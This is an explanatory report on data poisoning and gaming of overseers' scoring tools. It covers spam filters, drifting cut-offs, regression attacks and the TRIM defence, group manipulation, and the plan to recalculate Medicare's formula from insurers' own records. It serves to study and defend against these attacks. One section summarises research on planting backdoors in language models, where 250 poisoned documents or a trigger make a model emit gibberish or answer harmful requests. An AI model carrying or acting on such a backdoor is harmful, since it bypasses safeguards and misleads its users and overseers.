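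Asking people how they expect others to respond would be cheaper than measuring the responses. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 171 people, but the costs implied by the answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. The online appendix estimates how a rule based on these guesses would perform. For income, the model predicts that the disclosed rule's error would fall from $3.88 to $3.64, most of the way to the $3.59 achieved with measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses would bring no improvement.

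The difficulty of faking a behavior can also change after the designer has measured it. A program that sends texts automatically would make texting much easier to fake, and the designer would have to measure the difficulty again.

The method also assumes that a change in behaviour leaves the underlying quality unchanged. This was reasonable in Nairobi, since making more calls does not turn someone into a high earner, but it is often wrong for a regulator. The hypothetical factories could easily improve their scores by doing their overdue machine checks, which is what the inspectorate wants. A method that counted this as gaming would put less weight on overdue checks and weaken the incentive to do them. The designer has to separate false reports from real repairs before estimating how hard it is to change an input, and the data may not show which is which.

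Firms also have far more at stake. Participants who knew the rule earned about $4 a week, whereas extra diagnoses could bring a large Medicare insurer hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In the model, a reward a thousand times larger produces a shift in behavior a thousand times larger, unless changing behavior also becomes harder. No experiment with phone users can show whether that holds for a firm.

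The effect of cutting a reward also depends on how much effort or money each further manipulation takes. A participant has to make an effort for every extra text, but an insurer can pay once for software that searches medical records and then add each further diagnosis for very little. If Medicare halved the payment for a diagnosis, the insurer might report just as many, as long as the total still covered the cost of the software. The overpayment would then fall by half, rather than by three-quarters as in the lender's example. A moderate cut in the weight would therefore achieve less against such a firm, and the overseer might have to lower the weight until the search was unprofitable.

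A firm that lies to its regulator can also be fined or prosecuted, while the participants in Nairobi broke no rule by texting their friends. In the model, an expected penalty that grows with the size of the lie further deters shifting. The overseer can strengthen that deterrent by checking more reports, and can then give the data more weight without inviting as much gaming.

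## False reports to mail filters and laboratory tests of poisoned training data

Unlike the phone users in Nairobi, who wanted to raise their own scores, spammers have tried to change the rule itself. Gmail lets users mark a message in the spam folder as "not spam", and these reports can serve as labels when Google retrains its filter. In the overview *Attacks against machine learning*, Google researcher Bursztein (2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as not spam. If the filter had learned from those reports, it would have let similar messages through to everyone.

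Google saw at least four large attempts to poison its mail filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how many false reports the attempts involved or whether any attempt shifted the filter. The campaigns are good evidence that scored parties will try to poison a tool in daily use, but they don't show how well poisoning works.

A spammer needs email accounts to submit false reports, and Bursztein describes a busy black market in them. A licensed insurer or bank can't buy thousands of identities so easily. It also risks much more than a spammer, who is scored by a company with no legal authority over him. And it seldom supplies the labels in the training data, because an inspector or investigator usually decides whether a firm broke the rules. There are exceptions. For example, the Federal Reserve fitted a model using banks' own reports of their operational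 losses.

Bursztein recommends three countermeasures. The first is to limit how many training examples each user can contribute, or to give a user's reports less weight as the user sends more. The second is to run the old and new filters on the same mail and see how much their results differ. The third is a "golden" test set of known attacks and normal messages, which a new filter must classify correctly before it goes into service. He doesn't say which of these, if any, stopped the four attempts.

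False reports can also hurt someone else. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's score in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein warns that attackers have also sent fake approval to innocent people's content, either to hide their own activity or to get the content's owner punished. An overseer that finds poisoned data favouring one firm therefore can't assume that firm supplied it.

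### How a cut-off drifts

Poisoning can also work slowly, without any false labels. Suppose a health programme automatically pays every claim up to a cut-off and sends larger claims to a reviewer. Each month it resets the cut-off to the average accepted claim plus $50. Honest claims average $100 and the programme accepts all of them, so the cut-off starts at $150.

Now a dishonest group starts to file a tenth of all claims, each exactly at the cut-off. In the first month the average rises to $105 and the cut-off to $155. The group then claims $155 each time, which raises the average to $105.50. The increases keep shrinking, and the average settles at about $106. If the group files a share *a* of the claims, the average settles at

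100 + 50 × a ÷ (1 − a)

| Share of claims at the cut-off | Average settles at | Cut-off settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $106 | $156 |
| 25% | $117 | $167 |
| 50% | $150 | $200 |
| 80% | $300 | $350 |

The honest claims slow the average's rise, and their effect grows as the average gets higher. Without them, the cut-off would rise by $50 a month for ever.

A firm with 5% of the market can hardly move this cut-off, but one with half the market can raise it by a third. Overseers should therefore worry most about industries in which one firm supplies much of the data. The same arithmetic would apply to Medicare if it fitted its payment formula to the records of a few large insurers. Small firms can together have the same effect without conspiring. If ten firms, each with 5% of the claims, separately decide to claim the maximum, the cut-off also ends up at $200.

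This kind of poisoning makes money for the poisoner, because the programme pays every inflated claim. The owner of the bad factory, by contrast, had to put up with five inspections at its good factories. But this poisoning is also easy to spot, because anyone who plotted the claims would see half of them exactly at the limit.

The formula comes from Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. They studied software that protects a web server by flagging any request too far from the average of recent ones. An attacker can get a harmful request past it by first sending odd but acceptable requests, which move the average towards the harmful one. For 20 known attacks, Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker would have to supply between about 5% and 15% of the server's traffic. They simulated one attack for which the formula gave 15.2%, and it succeeded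 with 16% of the traffic but failed with 14%. In the claims example, this attack would correspond to a claim of about $159.

Kloft and Laskov also describe two ways to slow the drift, one of which is to have the software average over everything it has ever seen. The number of false records an attacker needs then grows exponentially with the distance he wants to cover. But the tool also stops adapting to real change, such as a general rise in prices.

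The other method is to watch for false alarms. When the average moves towards the attacker, some ordinary requests on the far side fall outside the accepted range. The operator can hold new data back, for example for a day, and measure the false alarms before using it. If there are too many, the operator stops the updates and reloads a safe earlier version. This would not help the health programme, because raising the cut-off never causes an honest claim to be flagged. The programme would have to test each new cut-off on claims it already knew to be excessive.

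### Spam that was labelled correctly

The first poisoning attacks researchers demonstrated targeted security software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a classification of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, dates them to 2006, for software that detects computer worms, and 2008, for spam filters. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues reported the spam experiment in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*.

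Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. It scores each word from 0 (typical of good mail) to 1 (typical of spam), based on how often the word appears in the spam and good mail it was trained on. They trained it on 10,000 real messages, half of them spam. They assumed that an attacker could send messages but could not choose the labels, so every attack message went into the training data correctly labelled as spam.

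The attack worked by filling messages with ordinary words. Suppose "invoice" appears in 50 of the 5,000 good messages and in 5 of the 5,000 spam messages. Before some smoothing that SpamBayes applies, the word's score is 0.09. The attacker then sends 101 messages that each contain a whole dictionary. "Invoice" now appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.68. The score of a word that appears in most messages would hardly change, but most words are rare, and the attack messages easily outnumber the genuine messages that contain a rare word.

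With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of good messages. Nelson and colleagues thought most users would gain nothing from such a filter and might switch it off, which would let all the spam through. The 1% figure is a little misleading because the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the genuine messages together.

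A second attack aimed to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent spam full of words that the bid was likely to contain. When he guessed only 30% of the words correctly, 300 attack messages changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 messages tested.

Spammers who mark spam as "not spam" control the labels, whereas Nelson's attackers controlled only the content. NIST makes the same distinction and calls attacks that control only the content "clean-label" poisoning. Clean-label poisoning is probably more relevant to a regulator, since a regulated firm usually fills in the return and someone else records the result.

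Nelson and colleagues tested two defences. One trains a small filter with and without each new message, and rejects the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse. In a preliminary test this caught every dictionary message without rejecting any ordinary spam. It failed against the attack on a single bid, because that attack does no visible harm until the bid arrives. The other defence adjusts the filter's cut-offs to the new scores. This stopped the filter from marking good mail as spam, but it labelled almost all real spam "unsure".

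### Loans, drug doses and house prices

Overseers often use regression to fit payment formulas, as CMS does for Medicare. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) made the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. They used three public datasets to predict the interest rate on a loan, a patient's weekly dose of the blood thinner warfarin, and the sale price of a house. They took 1,400 records from each dataset and added enough false ones to make up 4% to 20% of the training data.

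A computer program made the false records. It copied real records, replaced each true answer with one at the opposite end of the range, then repeatedly adjusted the records in whichever direction made the refitted formula worse. Every value stayed within the normal range.

With 20% false records, the warfarin formula's recommended dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients, and by at least 359% for a tenth of them, under one common type of regression. With 8% false records, the dose still changed by 75% or more for half of the patients. For house prices, the squared error under another type of regression rose to about 60 times its normal level. The attacks did less damage to the loan formula, which had fitted its data poorly to begin with.

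In the strongest version of the attack, the program had all the genuine training data, which is more than most firms would have. The attack usually did about as much damage when the program had only a similar set of data to work from. A cruder method, which needed only summary statistics and the ability to query the formula, was slightly less effective and took a fraction of a second.

These experiments measure how much damage an attacker can do, not how much a firm can gain. An insurer would want an error that raises its own payments without making the formula so absurd that the overseer rejects it. Jagielski and colleagues left attacks with a specific target for later work. A 20% share is a lot of data for one party to control, although not unusual for a large firm in a concentrated market.

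### Refitting on the records that agree

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence called TRIM, which repeatedly refits the formula to the records that fit it best. In the simplest case, the formula is a flat payment equal to the average cost of a treatment. Suppose the overseer has ten records, eight honest ones that give a cost of $10,000 and two false ones that give $30,000. An ordinary average would set the payment at $14,000.

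1. The overseer tells the method how many records to keep, in this case eight.
2. The method picks eight records at random and fits the formula to them. If it happens to pick seven honest records and one false one, the payment is $12,500.
3. It measures how far each of the ten records is from that payment. The honest ones are $2,500 away and the false ones $17,500.
4. It keeps the eight closest records, which are now all honest, and refits. The payment becomes $10,000.
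5. It repeats the last two steps until the fit stops improving.

In every experiment, TRIM brought the formula's error to no more than 1% above what it would have been with clean data. Older methods for dealing with odd records did much worse and sometimes increased the error. Nelson and colleagues' test, which judges each record separately, failed because no single false record did much harm. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) returned to the warfarin data with a different attack, which raised the average error by up to 31%. A related defence called iTrim cut that increase to about a tenth.

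The method requires the overseer to say how many records are false, which it will rarely know. If the overseer expects one false record in the example when there are two, the method keeps nine records and sets the payment at about $12,200. If the overseer expects too many, the method discards good data.

The method also requires most of the records to be accurate. If six of the ten records falsely list $30,000 and the overseer keeps six, the method can select the false ones because they agree perfectly with each other.

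Even with an honest majority, an unlucky start can ruin the result. Suppose the data contains five honest records of $10,000 and four false ones of $30,000, and the method keeps five. If it starts with four false records and one honest one, the payment is $26,000. The false records are closest to that figure, so the method keeps them and the payment stays at $26,000. About 36% of random starts end this way. The overseer can reduce this risk by running the method many times and choosing the result with the smallest error, but Jagielski and colleagues point out that no efficient method is guaranteed to find the best set of records.

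The most serious problem for a regulator is that an unusual record may be true. Suppose the two records of $30,000 come from a hospital that takes the most difficult patients. The method would still discard them, and the programme would underpay that hospital. Jagielski and colleagues prove a guarantee about the best set of records. If there is one false record for every five genuine ones, the error on a subset containing 80% of the genuine records is at most 1.25 times the error of the clean formula. The guarantee also leaves out the other 20%, which may belong to the patients that a payment formula is supposed to protect. Someone has to look at the discarded records before the overseer treats them as false.

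### A share of the data or a number of documents

In the claims example and the regression tests, the attacker's share of the data mattered most. A newer result about large language models seems to contradict this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

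The researchers added false documents to the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone uses a trigger phrase. Each document contained some ordinary text, the trigger, and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked on all four model sizes with 250, and the models then wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

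The same pattern held for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further for a particular job. Souly and colleagues taught one model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean examples as when there were 1,000.

A likely explanation is that no honest document contains the trigger, so a million more of them would provide no evidence against what the model learns from the false ones. In the claims example, by contrast, every honest claim pulls the average back towards $100. The spam experiment was in between, since a few genuine messages did contain "invoice". In each case, the attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the evidence on the particular point he wants to change.

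In *The AI Threat to Fraud Detection*, Miller imagines a criminal network that knows a state will train a fraud detector on two years of unemployment claims. The network files many fraudulent claims that look ordinary, and some legitimate-looking ones with suspicious features, so that the detector learns the wrong patterns. Miller describes no real incident, but she cites research in which 0.001% of the training data was enough to degrade a model. That share may be enough to teach a model to react to a rare trigger, but in the claims example it would raise the $150 cut-off by about a twentieth of a cent.

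Miller also describes a backdoor in which a particular sequence of digits in the phone number field makes a claim look legitimate. This attack is more plausible with little data, and it is hard to find because the detector would perform normally on every other claim. The criminals would still need the agency to pay the claims that contain the sequence and record them as legitimate. A regulated firm could manage that more easily than a gang. It could put an odd phrase into the returns of its well-run subsidiaries, let inspectors truthfully clear them, and later use the phrase in the return of a badly run one.

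Nobody seems to have tested such a scheme on a regulator's tool. Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours and did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives the later stages that a commercial model goes through. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Few firms file 250 returns, although a health insurer files far more claims.

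### Acting together

Several parties can also agree to plant a pattern. Moritz Hardt and colleagues published a model of this in 2023, which *Performative Prediction* (2023) summarises. In the model, some of the people whose data a company collects follow a common plan, and the company trains its tool on their data mixed with everyone else's. In one such plan, which the later literature calls "planting a signal", the members all change their data in the same distinctive way so that the tool links the change to the result they want.

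Suppose 10,000 firms file returns and half of them comply with the rules. A hundred compliant firms, 1% of the industry, agree to include a strange phrase that only ten other firms happen to use. At least 100 of the 110 returns with the phrase are then compliant, so an accurate tool will treat the phrase as strong evidence of compliance, and a member that later breaks the rules can keep using it to look compliant. If 1,000 other firms already used the phrase, only about 55% of the returns containing it would be compliant, and the phrase would be nearly worthless as evidence.

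Researchers have mostly had more sympathetic groups in mind, such as listeners who want a streaming service to recommend lesser-known artists or drivers who want higher fares from a ride-hailing company, but the same mathematics would apply to a cartel. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) uses the word "cartel" and points out that a tool may withstand any single dishonest participant but still fail against a group that pools its data. It also finds that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

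Groups can reduce each other's success. In experiments with two groups, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a group with nearly 100% success on its own could drop to nearly 25% when the other was active. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that members' mistakes in carrying out the plan reduced a group's success, especially mistakes in the labels, so organisers may do better with a small disciplined group than a large careless one. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues extended the theory to any number of groups in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025). In a sequel, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), they derived bounds on success that a group can calculate while knowing only part of what the others are doing, and checked the bounds on artificial data and US Census data.

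Regulated firms would find such a plan risky. A hundred firms can't share a secret phrase without many people knowing about it, and in the KPMG case one partner's suspicions were enough to end the scheme. Rival firms may also want different results from the tool. The greater danger is probably a change that benefits all of them, such as higher payments, because each firm then has a reason to push the tool's results in the same direction without being asked.

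### A tool that learns from its own decisions

An overseer can spoil its own training data even when no one attacks it. Labels from human experts are expensive, so the overseer may let the tool label new cases and then retrain it on those labels. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, analysed what happens when the people being scored also adapt to the tool. Their main example is a college that uses a model to choose students.

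In their example of one round, the college starts with four past cases, two qualified and two unqualified. Four new applicants have studied last year's rule and improved their applications. Three are now qualified, but the model accepts all four and labels them all "qualified". Human experts add two more cases, one qualified and one unqualified. Seven of the college's ten cases are now labelled qualified, which raises the share from 50% to 70%, so the next model will accept applicants more readily.

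Xie and Zhang prove that under their assumptions the acceptance rate rises every round. If human labels are scarce enough compared with the model's own, the model eventually accepts everyone. In many of their tests, this tended to happen with one human label for every 20 from the model. The share of applicants who are actually qualified can fall from one round to the next, because people have less reason to improve when the model accepts more of them.

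They assume the best of the applicants, treating all their changes as genuine improvements. If applicants faked their improvements, as scored parties often do, the gap between the tool's labels and the truth would presumably be wider. An inspectorate would have this problem if it counted every factory its tool passed over as safe. The random inspections that Engstrom and Ho recommend would provide some labels that don't depend on the tool.

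### Safeguards and what they cost

The easiest safeguard is to record data provenance, meaning where each training record came from, who submitted it and when. Miller recommends this for government fraud detectors. The other measures depend on it, because an overseer has to know which records a firm submitted before limiting the firm's influence or removing those records. Recording provenance takes some administrative work, and it doesn't show whether a properly identified firm told the truth.

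Limiting each source's influence is more effective against drift. If one firm files half of the claims in the earlier example and the programme gives them a combined weight of only 10%, the average settles at $106 instead of $150. The limit has to apply to everything with the same owner, or the firm can avoid it by splitting into five firms. Capping the number of records isn't enough, because Nelson's attackers needed only 101 very long messages.

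The limit disadvantages large honest firms. Suppose the big firm's patients actually cost $120 each and everyone else's cost $100. The correct average is $110, but with the limit the programme calculates $102. A regulator would have to decide whether false data is a greater risk than giving too little weight to half of the market.

Waiting before retraining gives auditors time to check a sample of the new records. It also leaves the tool out of date for longer, and Miller argues that a fraud detector that stays the same for years is an easy target. She wants contracts to require continuous updating, which would give a poisoner more chances to influence the tool. One compromise is to collect data continuously but use each batch only after a random sample has passed an audit. That requires enough auditors, and an audit could still miss fraud that takes years to come to light.

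A clean test set contains cases whose right answers the overseer has checked independently. Building one is expensive because people have to investigate each case, and it must be updated regularly as the industry changes. It is also poor at detecting narrow attacks. If poisoning affects one case in 1,000, a test set of 500 cases has only a 39% chance of containing any affected cases, and a single error would look like chance.

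Bursztein's other test compares the new tool with the old one and doesn't require known right answers. A patient attacker can get around it by keeping every change small. If the overseer accepts any shift of up to 2% a month, a cut-off can rise by 27% in a year without setting off an alarm. The overseer should therefore also compare the tool with a version at least a year old, although it will then have to work out how much of the difference is due to real change in the industry.

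If all of this fails, the overseer can go back to an earlier version of the tool, provided it kept that version and knows roughly when the poisoning began. The old version will not reflect any real changes since then, and restoring it does not recover money the programme has already paid out. A payment formula written into regulations may also take months to change. Unless the overseer removes the false records from the training data, the next retraining will bring the problem back.

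## The proposal to recalculate the Medicare formula from insurers' own records

CMS fits the present Medicare formula to data from patients in traditional Medicare, so insurers can't poison it. CMS has been building a version fitted instead to encounter data, the records that insurers submit of each visit, hospital stay or other service. Insurers would then supply both the diagnoses that CMS scores and the diagnoses and spending from which it calculates the coefficients.

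As Johnson notes, the law requires CMS to reduce insurers' scores for heavier coding only until the formula uses the insurers' own data on diagnoses, costs and care. CMS's *Report to Congress* (2024) lists such a formula under ongoing research, and in January 2025 CMS (2025) said it could start phasing one in as early as 2027.

CMS then left the idea out of its plans for 2027, proposing in January 2026 only to refit the formula on newer data from traditional Medicare (CMS, 2026). By April it had dropped that plan too, to give insurers more time to adjust to Version 28, according to CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026). Payments in 2027 will therefore depend on coefficients fitted to diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019. CMS usually proposes each year's formula the January before, so a version based on insurers' records probably could not start before 2028.

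MedPAC discussed the proposal in March and September 2026 without taking a position. MedPAC's *September 2026 public meeting transcript* (2026) shows that most commissioners wanted the staff to fit a trial version and see how the coefficients change. The staff plan to return to the subject in spring 2027 and may publish a chapter that June.

### The case for using insurers' records

The main argument is that a formula should be fitted to the people whose care it prices. In the earlier example of ten patients, the programme overpaid because doctors in traditional Medicare had recorded only half of the cases. If the programme had fitted the formula to the insurer's complete records, it would have priced the condition at its true cost of $2,000 and paid exactly what the patients' care cost.

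Insurers also restrict members to certain hospitals and require approval for some treatments, so a diabetic may cost them more or less than a diabetic costs traditional Medicare. In *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level*, Johnson (2026) expects coefficients based on insurers' own spending to make payments to individual plans more accurate, but can't yet say whether the 0.166 coefficient for diabetes would rise or fall.

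Traditional Medicare is also becoming a worse source of data as people leave it. Commissioner Tamara Konetzka said it was increasingly untenable to keep basing the formula on a shrinking and selected group.

It is hard to tell how inaccurate the present formula is for individual plans. Johnson divided each plan's bid by its members' average risk score and adjusted for geography. If the scores captured every difference in members' health, the remaining variation would come only from factors such as efficiency and profit. The adjusted bid at the 90th percentile was about 40% higher than the one at the 10th, but this is weak evidence of a faulty formula because plans do differ in efficiency and profit.

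The proposal also faces an economic objection. Michael Chernew, who chaired MedPAC until this year, pointed out in March that if insurers found a cheaper way to treat diabetes, the diabetes coefficient would fall and they would lose the saving. Payments would be closer to costs, but insurers would have less reason to attract diabetics and treat them efficiently.

### What the records leave out

CMS would need to know what each member's care cost, and the encounter data often don't show it. Some insurers pay a medical group a fixed sum per patient, called capitation. The group still reports its visits, but the payment on each record is typically zero, as commissioner Kenny Kan explained in MedPAC's *March 2026 public meeting transcript* (2026).

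CMS could instead price every recorded service at what traditional Medicare pays for it. This would replace the zeros, but the formula would reflect how much care insurers provide rather than what they pay for it. That weakens the argument that the formula would match insurers' own costs. CMS would also have to decide whether to count care that the insurer refused to pay for.

Other records are missing altogether. According to commissioner Brian Miller, insurers' records are more than 90% complete for most kinds of service, though the figure is sometimes in the high 80s. Missing records do little harm if they are spread evenly. If a tenth of all spending were missing, the estimate for diabetes would fall from $1,727 to $1,554 and the national average from $10,402 to $9,362, so the coefficient would stay at 0.166. But if the only spending missing were a tenth of the extra care for diabetics,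 the coefficient would fall to about 0.15.

Miller expects insurers to submit nearly everything once billions of dollars depend on it. That is plausible, but the same money would also give them a reason to submit false or padded records.

### Twenty-five extra cases

Suppose insurers A and B each have 50 members with diabetes and report them correctly. Each insurer gets a credit of 8.3 (50 times the coefficient of 0.166), which is the amount diabetes adds to its members' combined risk score. A then reports diabetes for another 25 members, who cost no more than members without the diagnosis.

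Under the present formula, the coefficient stays at 0.166 and A's credit rises to 12.45. If CMS refits the formula on the two insurers' records, the 100 real cases still add 16.6 units of cost, where one unit is an average person's yearly spending. CMS spreads that cost over 125 recorded cases, so the coefficient falls to about 0.133.

| | Honest reports | A adds 25 cases, fixed formula | After recalculation |
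|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.133 |
| A's credit | 8.30 | 12.45 | 9.96 |
| B's credit | 8.30 | 8.30 | 6.64 |
| Total | 16.60 | 20.75 | 16.60 |

Recalculation removes the increase in total credit, but A still gains 1.66, all of it from B. B's members are as sick as before, and B has reported nothing false.

The example assumes that both insurers record every real case, that real cases cost them the same, and that the calculation uses only their records. If the 25 extra members were mildly ill and cost a little more than healthy ones, the coefficient would fall by less.

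B can protect itself by adding 25 cases of its own. The coefficient then falls to 0.111 and both insurers are back at 8.3, but both have paid people to search medical records. Commissioner Greg Poulsen said in March that consultants used to promise him ten dollars for every dollar he spent on coding, and that since Version 28 they have promised eight. In the example, A keeps 40% of what it would have gained under the fixed formula. If recalculation also left 40% of the eight dollars consultants promise, coding would still bring in more than three dollars for each dollar spent.

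The correction may also come late. If CMS waited as long between the data and the payments as it has with the present formula, A could collect its full gain for years. CMS updates the average used to scale the scores more often than it updates the formula, and in the new system those updates could recover the excess sooner. But they would lower every insurer's scores, including B's, by the same percentage.

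### When the spending is inflated too

A's extra diagnoses change the formula to A's disadvantage, whereas the factory owner's false returns moved the cut-off in the owner's favour. To profit from corrupting the formula, A would also have to raise the recorded spending.

Suppose A also reports $1,727 of additional care for each of the 25 members, or about $43,000 in total. In the data they now look like real diabetics. The coefficient returns to 0.166 and A's credit to 12.45. B's credit returns to 8.3, so A's second deception repairs the harm that the first did to B. (The extra spending also raises the national average slightly, which lowers every score a little.)

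If A actually provided that care, the scheme would lose money at first. Raising A's credit from 9.96 to 12.45 is worth about $26,000 a year at average spending, and with a 65% rebate A would receive about $17,000 of it. Poulsen made a similar point in September about using last year's spending to predict this year's. He said a company could inflate its spending but would not usually give up profit now to earn more later.

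His argument is weaker if CMS uses one year's spending to set payments for several years. A could spend the $43,000 in the year that CMS uses and recover it in under three years of payments. But A would have to guess which year that is, since CMS can choose it afterwards.

A could also inflate the records without spending the money. If CMS used reported payments, an insurer that owns clinics could pay them higher prices and keep the money within the company. Standard prices would prevent this, but a medical group paid a fixed sum could still record more minor services, and CMS would assign each one a price although the insurer had paid nothing extra. Recording services that nobody provided would be fraud, but a doctor who orders an extra inexpensive test for every diabetic may not be breaking any rule.

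### How market share changes the incentive

The insurer's share of the records affects the two kinds of manipulation in opposite ways. In the table, the total is always 100 real cases, and A adds one case for every two real cases it has, at no extra cost.

| A's real cases | Cases added | New coefficient | Part of the fixed-formula gain that A keeps | Other insurers' loss of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
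| 10 | 5 | 0.158 | 86% | 5% |
| 50 | 25 | 0.133 | 40% | 20% |
| 90 | 45 | 0.114 | 7% | 31% |

A small insurer that records extra diagnoses keeps most of the gain because it barely affects the coefficient. A dominant insurer gains little from extra diagnoses alone, because it lowers the payment for its own real cases, but it seriously harms its rivals.

Inflating spending, by contrast, pays off faster for an insurer with more of the real cases. If A had 10 of the 100 real cases, it would need about 11 years of payments to recover the cost of real care for its added cases, but with 90 it would need less than two. Recalculation therefore discourages a dominant insurer from inflating diagnoses alone but gives it a reason to inflate spending as well.

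Commissioner Lynn Barr said in March that 80% of the volume is in the more commercial plans, which would "drive the coding". She noted that plans run by hospitals and doctors code differently, and that a formula fitted to everyone's records would mostly reflect the commercial plans' habits. This is B's problem in the example, and it can happen without any insurer intending it. An insurer that specialises in one disease could also supply much of the evidence on that disease, even if it has few members.

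### Who pays for the extra diagnoses

Whether extra coding costs Medicare money also depends on the benchmark, which CMS multiplies by the risk score. CMS calculates the benchmark by dividing a county's spending in traditional Medicare by the average risk score of the county's traditional Medicare patients. If CMS adopts a new formula for insurers' members, it must decide which formula to use for patients in traditional Medicare.

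MedPAC's staff examined three arrangements, using the plan from their earlier example, which bids $900 a month and receives $988 under current policy.

In scenario 1, CMS applies the insurer-based formula to everyone. Insurers' members then score 1.000 on average. Traditional Medicare patients have fewer recorded diagnoses and score 0.909, which raises the benchmark from $1,000 to $1,100. The plan receives $1,030, up from $988. The whole increase comes from ending the 5.9% reduction for heavier coding, a reduction CMS has said it does not intend to keep.

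In scenario 2, CMS scores insurers' members with the insurer-based formula and traditional patients with the current one. It sets each group's average score to 1.000. The benchmark stays at $1,000 and the plan receives $965. The plan would get the same amount, with no reduction, if its members had the same diagnoses on record as similar people in traditional Medicare.

A and B show what happens when coding then increases. Suppose each has 250 members, and the same county has 500 people in traditional Medicare, 100 of them with diabetes on record. This county stands for the whole country, bids stay at $900, and there is no 5.9% reduction. A's 25 false cases change the monthly payment per member as follows.

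| Arrangement | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present formula | +$10.79 | $0 | +$5.40 |
| Scenario 1: insurer-based formula for everyone | +$8.69 | $0 | +$4.35 |
| Scenario 2: separate formulas | +$4.32 | −$4.32 | $0 |

In scenario 1, the lower diabetes coefficient also reduces traditional patients' scores, to about 0.993. Their care costs as much as before, so dividing by the lower score raises the benchmark to about $1,007. This compensates B, but Medicare still pays A about 80% of what A would have gained under the present formula. In scenario 2, the benchmark doesn't change, and B pays for A's gain. The choice between the two arrangements therefore largely determines whether Medicare or the honest insurer bears the cost.

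Scenario 2 also assumes that insurers' members cost exactly as much to treat, on average, as people in traditional Medicare. MedPAC's staff think this assumption would cause only a small error now, because nearly all of the difference in scores comes from coding. The error could grow if sicker people moved from one system to the other. CMS could limit it by setting the averages separately for groups such as people on Medicaid.

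Scenario 3 removes traditional Medicare from the calculation. CMS would use the insurer-based formula and set benchmarks from insurers' spending, with an allowance for administration, profit and extra benefits. Extra diagnoses alone would again only move money between insurers, but inflated spending would raise the benchmarks and therefore total payments.

Kan called this a "circular payment dynamic", in which higher spending by insurers leads to higher benchmarks. Chernew warned that in a county with one dominant insurer, the benchmark would largely reflect that insurer's own spending. If an insurer with 90% of a county's members overstated its spending by 5%, the county average would rise by 4.5%. If one of twelve equal insurers did the same, the average would rise by only 0.4%. An honest insurer that found a cheaper way to care for its members would face a lower benchmark in the future.

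Kan and Miller preferred scenario 2, and nobody at the March meeting argued for scenario 1. The staff stressed that they had assumed no change in insurers' behaviour when calculating their figures. Chernew wanted MedPAC to test each arrangement against the ways insurers would respond to it.

### Data that insurers control less

Medicare could use some of the insurers' records without using all of them. Scenario 2 already keeps the benchmark out of the insurers' control, which protects Medicare's total but not insurers such as B. CMS would therefore still need a way to correct for differences in coding between insurers.

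One way is to use only records that are hard to inflate. Kan suggested hospital admissions, nursing home stays and dialysis. Johnson's examples are accepting a stroke or heart attack only if it appears on a hospital record, and using prescriptions to confirm a diagnosis. CMS could apply such rules both when it fits the formula and when it scores members. Its 2024 report to Congress also lists research on excluding diagnoses and costs that come from health risk assessments.

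Poulsen would rely more on past spending. He cited an old study in which one year's spending explained about 13% of the variation in people's spending the next year. Medicare's formulas explain between 12% and 19%, despite all the diagnoses they require. But insurers would still report the spending, so a dominant insurer could have a reason to inflate it.

Commissioner Scott Sarran suggested taking diagnoses only from certified AI scribes, which write up a visit from the conversation between doctor and patient. Chernew was sceptical because someone could design the visit as a series of questions about past illnesses, and the scribe would accurately record the answers. So even with an independent scribe, an insurer could affect which diagnoses are recorded if it can influence the conversation.

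The commissioners also disagreed about machine learning. Konetzka thought a more complex model might be justified despite its lack of transparency, and doubted that insurers should be able to see exactly how much each disease adds to their payments. Stacie Dusetzina wanted to know more about the quality of the data first, because a complex model might be easier to game.

The trial version that MedPAC may build would show how far the two sources of data disagree. But a lower coefficient for diabetes could mean that insurers treat diabetics more cheaply or that they record the diagnosis for healthier people. Blood sugar tests from a sample of members could help distinguish these explanations, provided that the insurers didn't choose the sample.
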